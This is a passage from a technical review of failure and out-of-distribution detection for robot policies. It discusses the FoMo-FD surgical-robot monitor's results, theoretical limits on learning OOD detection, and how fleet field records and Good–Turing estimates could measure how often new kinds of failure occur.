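All of these experiments were in simulation, and every moment after the change counted as anomalous whether or not the policy failed. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead tested a monitor on 320 failed runs covering 20 kinds of failure in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. Two of the four tasks, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt, used a real da Vinci robot with artificial tissue. The other two, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were simulated.

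The monitor, FoMo-FD, learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view normally changes after a short sequence of commands. Like logpZO, it converts a new observation into the matching noise and treats a large result as improbable, but it also accounts for the preceding images and commands. The threshold for each task is the highest score from 19 successful runs.

With a camera on the robot's wrist, FoMo-FD caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera, it caught only 46.2%.

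| Failures | Caught, wrist camera | Caught, fixed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Object dropped or poorly gripped | 96.7% | 24.4% |
| Object misplaced or misaligned | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| Scene disturbed | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Faulty sensing or movement | 99.0% | 55.0% |
| All failures that arose naturally | 87.8% | 20.0% |
| All failures that researchers induced | 98.7% | 56.5% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to held-out tests. With the wrist camera, FoMo-FD missed 12.2% of the failures that the policy produced by itself but only 1.3% of those that the researchers caused, for example by opening the gripper or overlaying blood on the images. Subtlety may explain part of this difference, because nine of the 11 natural failures it missed were misalignments, which are subtle however they arise. But if researchers tend to induce conspicuous failures, tests on induced failures will overstate how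 well a monitor works.

For some competing monitors, results on one kind of failure poorly predicted results on another. With the wrist camera, logpZO caught all 40 cases of blood obscuring the view, but none of the 20 in which the gripper drifted sideways while placing a ring and only 1 of 10 in which the camera image froze. FoMo-FD caught all 20 needle runs with distorted movements, but only 11 of them when the researchers removed the commands from its input.

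The 95% interval for FoMo-FD's detection rate, 92.8% to 97.4%, applies to new runs of the same 20 kinds. If a kind counts as caught when the monitor detects at least 90% of its runs, FoMo-FD caught 18 of the 20. Even if the 20 were a random sample, FoMo-FD could still miss as many as 28% of new kinds, the same upper limit as if it had caught nine out of nine. The 20 are also less varied than their number suggests, because several kinds, such as misalignment and blood, appear in two tasks.

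Huang and colleagues used no failures to train or calibrate the monitor, and they gave reasons for its window length that didn't depend on the results. Other window lengths did better with the fixed camera, which makes it less likely that they picked the length to suit the test. Across four training runs with different random seeds, detection with the wrist camera averaged 93.4%, slightly below the headline figure.

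### Whether detectors answer the right question

Critics argued in 2025 that out-of-distribution detectors often measure the wrong thing. A score may measure whether a network's features are unusual or its output is uncertain, which is not the same as whether the input comes from new conditions. Such a score can still perform well on a held-out test if unusual features or uncertain outputs happen to coincide with new conditions in the tested families of perturbations.

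In the stuck-actuator test in *OOD-RL-Bench*, for example, the density detector did best, although it doesn't compare the engine command with what the engine did. It responded because the fault carried the lander into unusual states. If a robot's controller compensated for a stuck actuator, the detector might miss the fault. A result for "actuator faults" would then be misleading even for another actuator fault.

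### When detection is possible in theory

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no method can, in general, learn to recognize unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. One obstacle is that no detector can reliably separate two conditions that produce the same readings. Even when familiar and unfamiliar data never overlap, detection can be impossible to learn without further restrictions. The researchers conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, although some realistic cases, such as images with clearly different content and style, are learnable.

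Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, examine which restrictions help. They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no number of examples fixed in advance can guarantee a low error rate in every case if there are sets of conditions of every size that could be split into familiar and unfamiliar in any way. Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 kinds of floor, and any selection of them could be the ones a robot normally walks on. Recordings from 100 normal floors don't show which of the other 900 are also normal, so the detector can only guess.

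This theorem may not apply to real robots, because their normal readings are not arbitrary. Joints have limits, and similar states usually produce similar movements. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a fixed number of examples is enough if the normal data lie in a region of limited size and unfamiliar data stay at least a minimum distance away from it. The detector can then accept every reading within that distance of a recorded one and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar reading, and its false alarms become rarer as recordings cover more of the normal region.

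The number of recordings could be enormous, because a quadruped's joint angles and speeds have too many combinations to cover them all. Computing recoverable sets on a grid is impractical for the same reason. But a walking robot's joints move together, so its normal states probably make up a tiny fraction of those combinations.

The assumption about distance is harder to defend. A delayed reading can be identical to a normal one, and a slow walk on wet tiles can look the same as a walk on dry ground. Adding commands or past readings to the detector's input separates some of these cases, as it did for the surgical robot, but successful runs can't show how far an unknown fault will lie from them. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because both real data and the benchmarks have helpful properties. If the benchmarks have more of these properties than real data, held-out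 tests will overestimate how well detectors work on real failures.

### What field records would add

Records from working robots could test this directly, because no designer chose the failures in them. A company could freeze a monitor on a set date, keep the sensor data from every later run, and score the monitor on the kinds of failure that first appeared after that date. With several monitors, it could also check whether those that did best on withheld families of perturbations also did best on the new kinds of failure.

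Field records also allow an estimate of how common surprises are. The Good–Turing method, from statistics, uses the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once:

P(next failure is a new kind) ≈ (number of kinds seen once) / (total number of failures)

If a fleet has recorded 400 failures and 24 kinds have occurred only once, about 6% of its next failures should be of a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide failures into kinds, and it assumes conditions stay the same and failures are independent. The 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's power cut had largely one cause, so counting them separately would make new kinds of failure look much too rare.

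Records are also biased, because they contain only the failures that somebody noticed. An arm that leaves a spill half wiped may trigger no alarm or complaint. To find such cases, staff would have to inspect a random sample of apparently successful runs. Collecting enough failures would also take a long time. A fleet that meets one new kind of failure a month would need almost two and a half years to collect the 29 required to show that the miss rate is below 10%, even if the monitor caught every one. The company would probably have retrained the policy several times by then.
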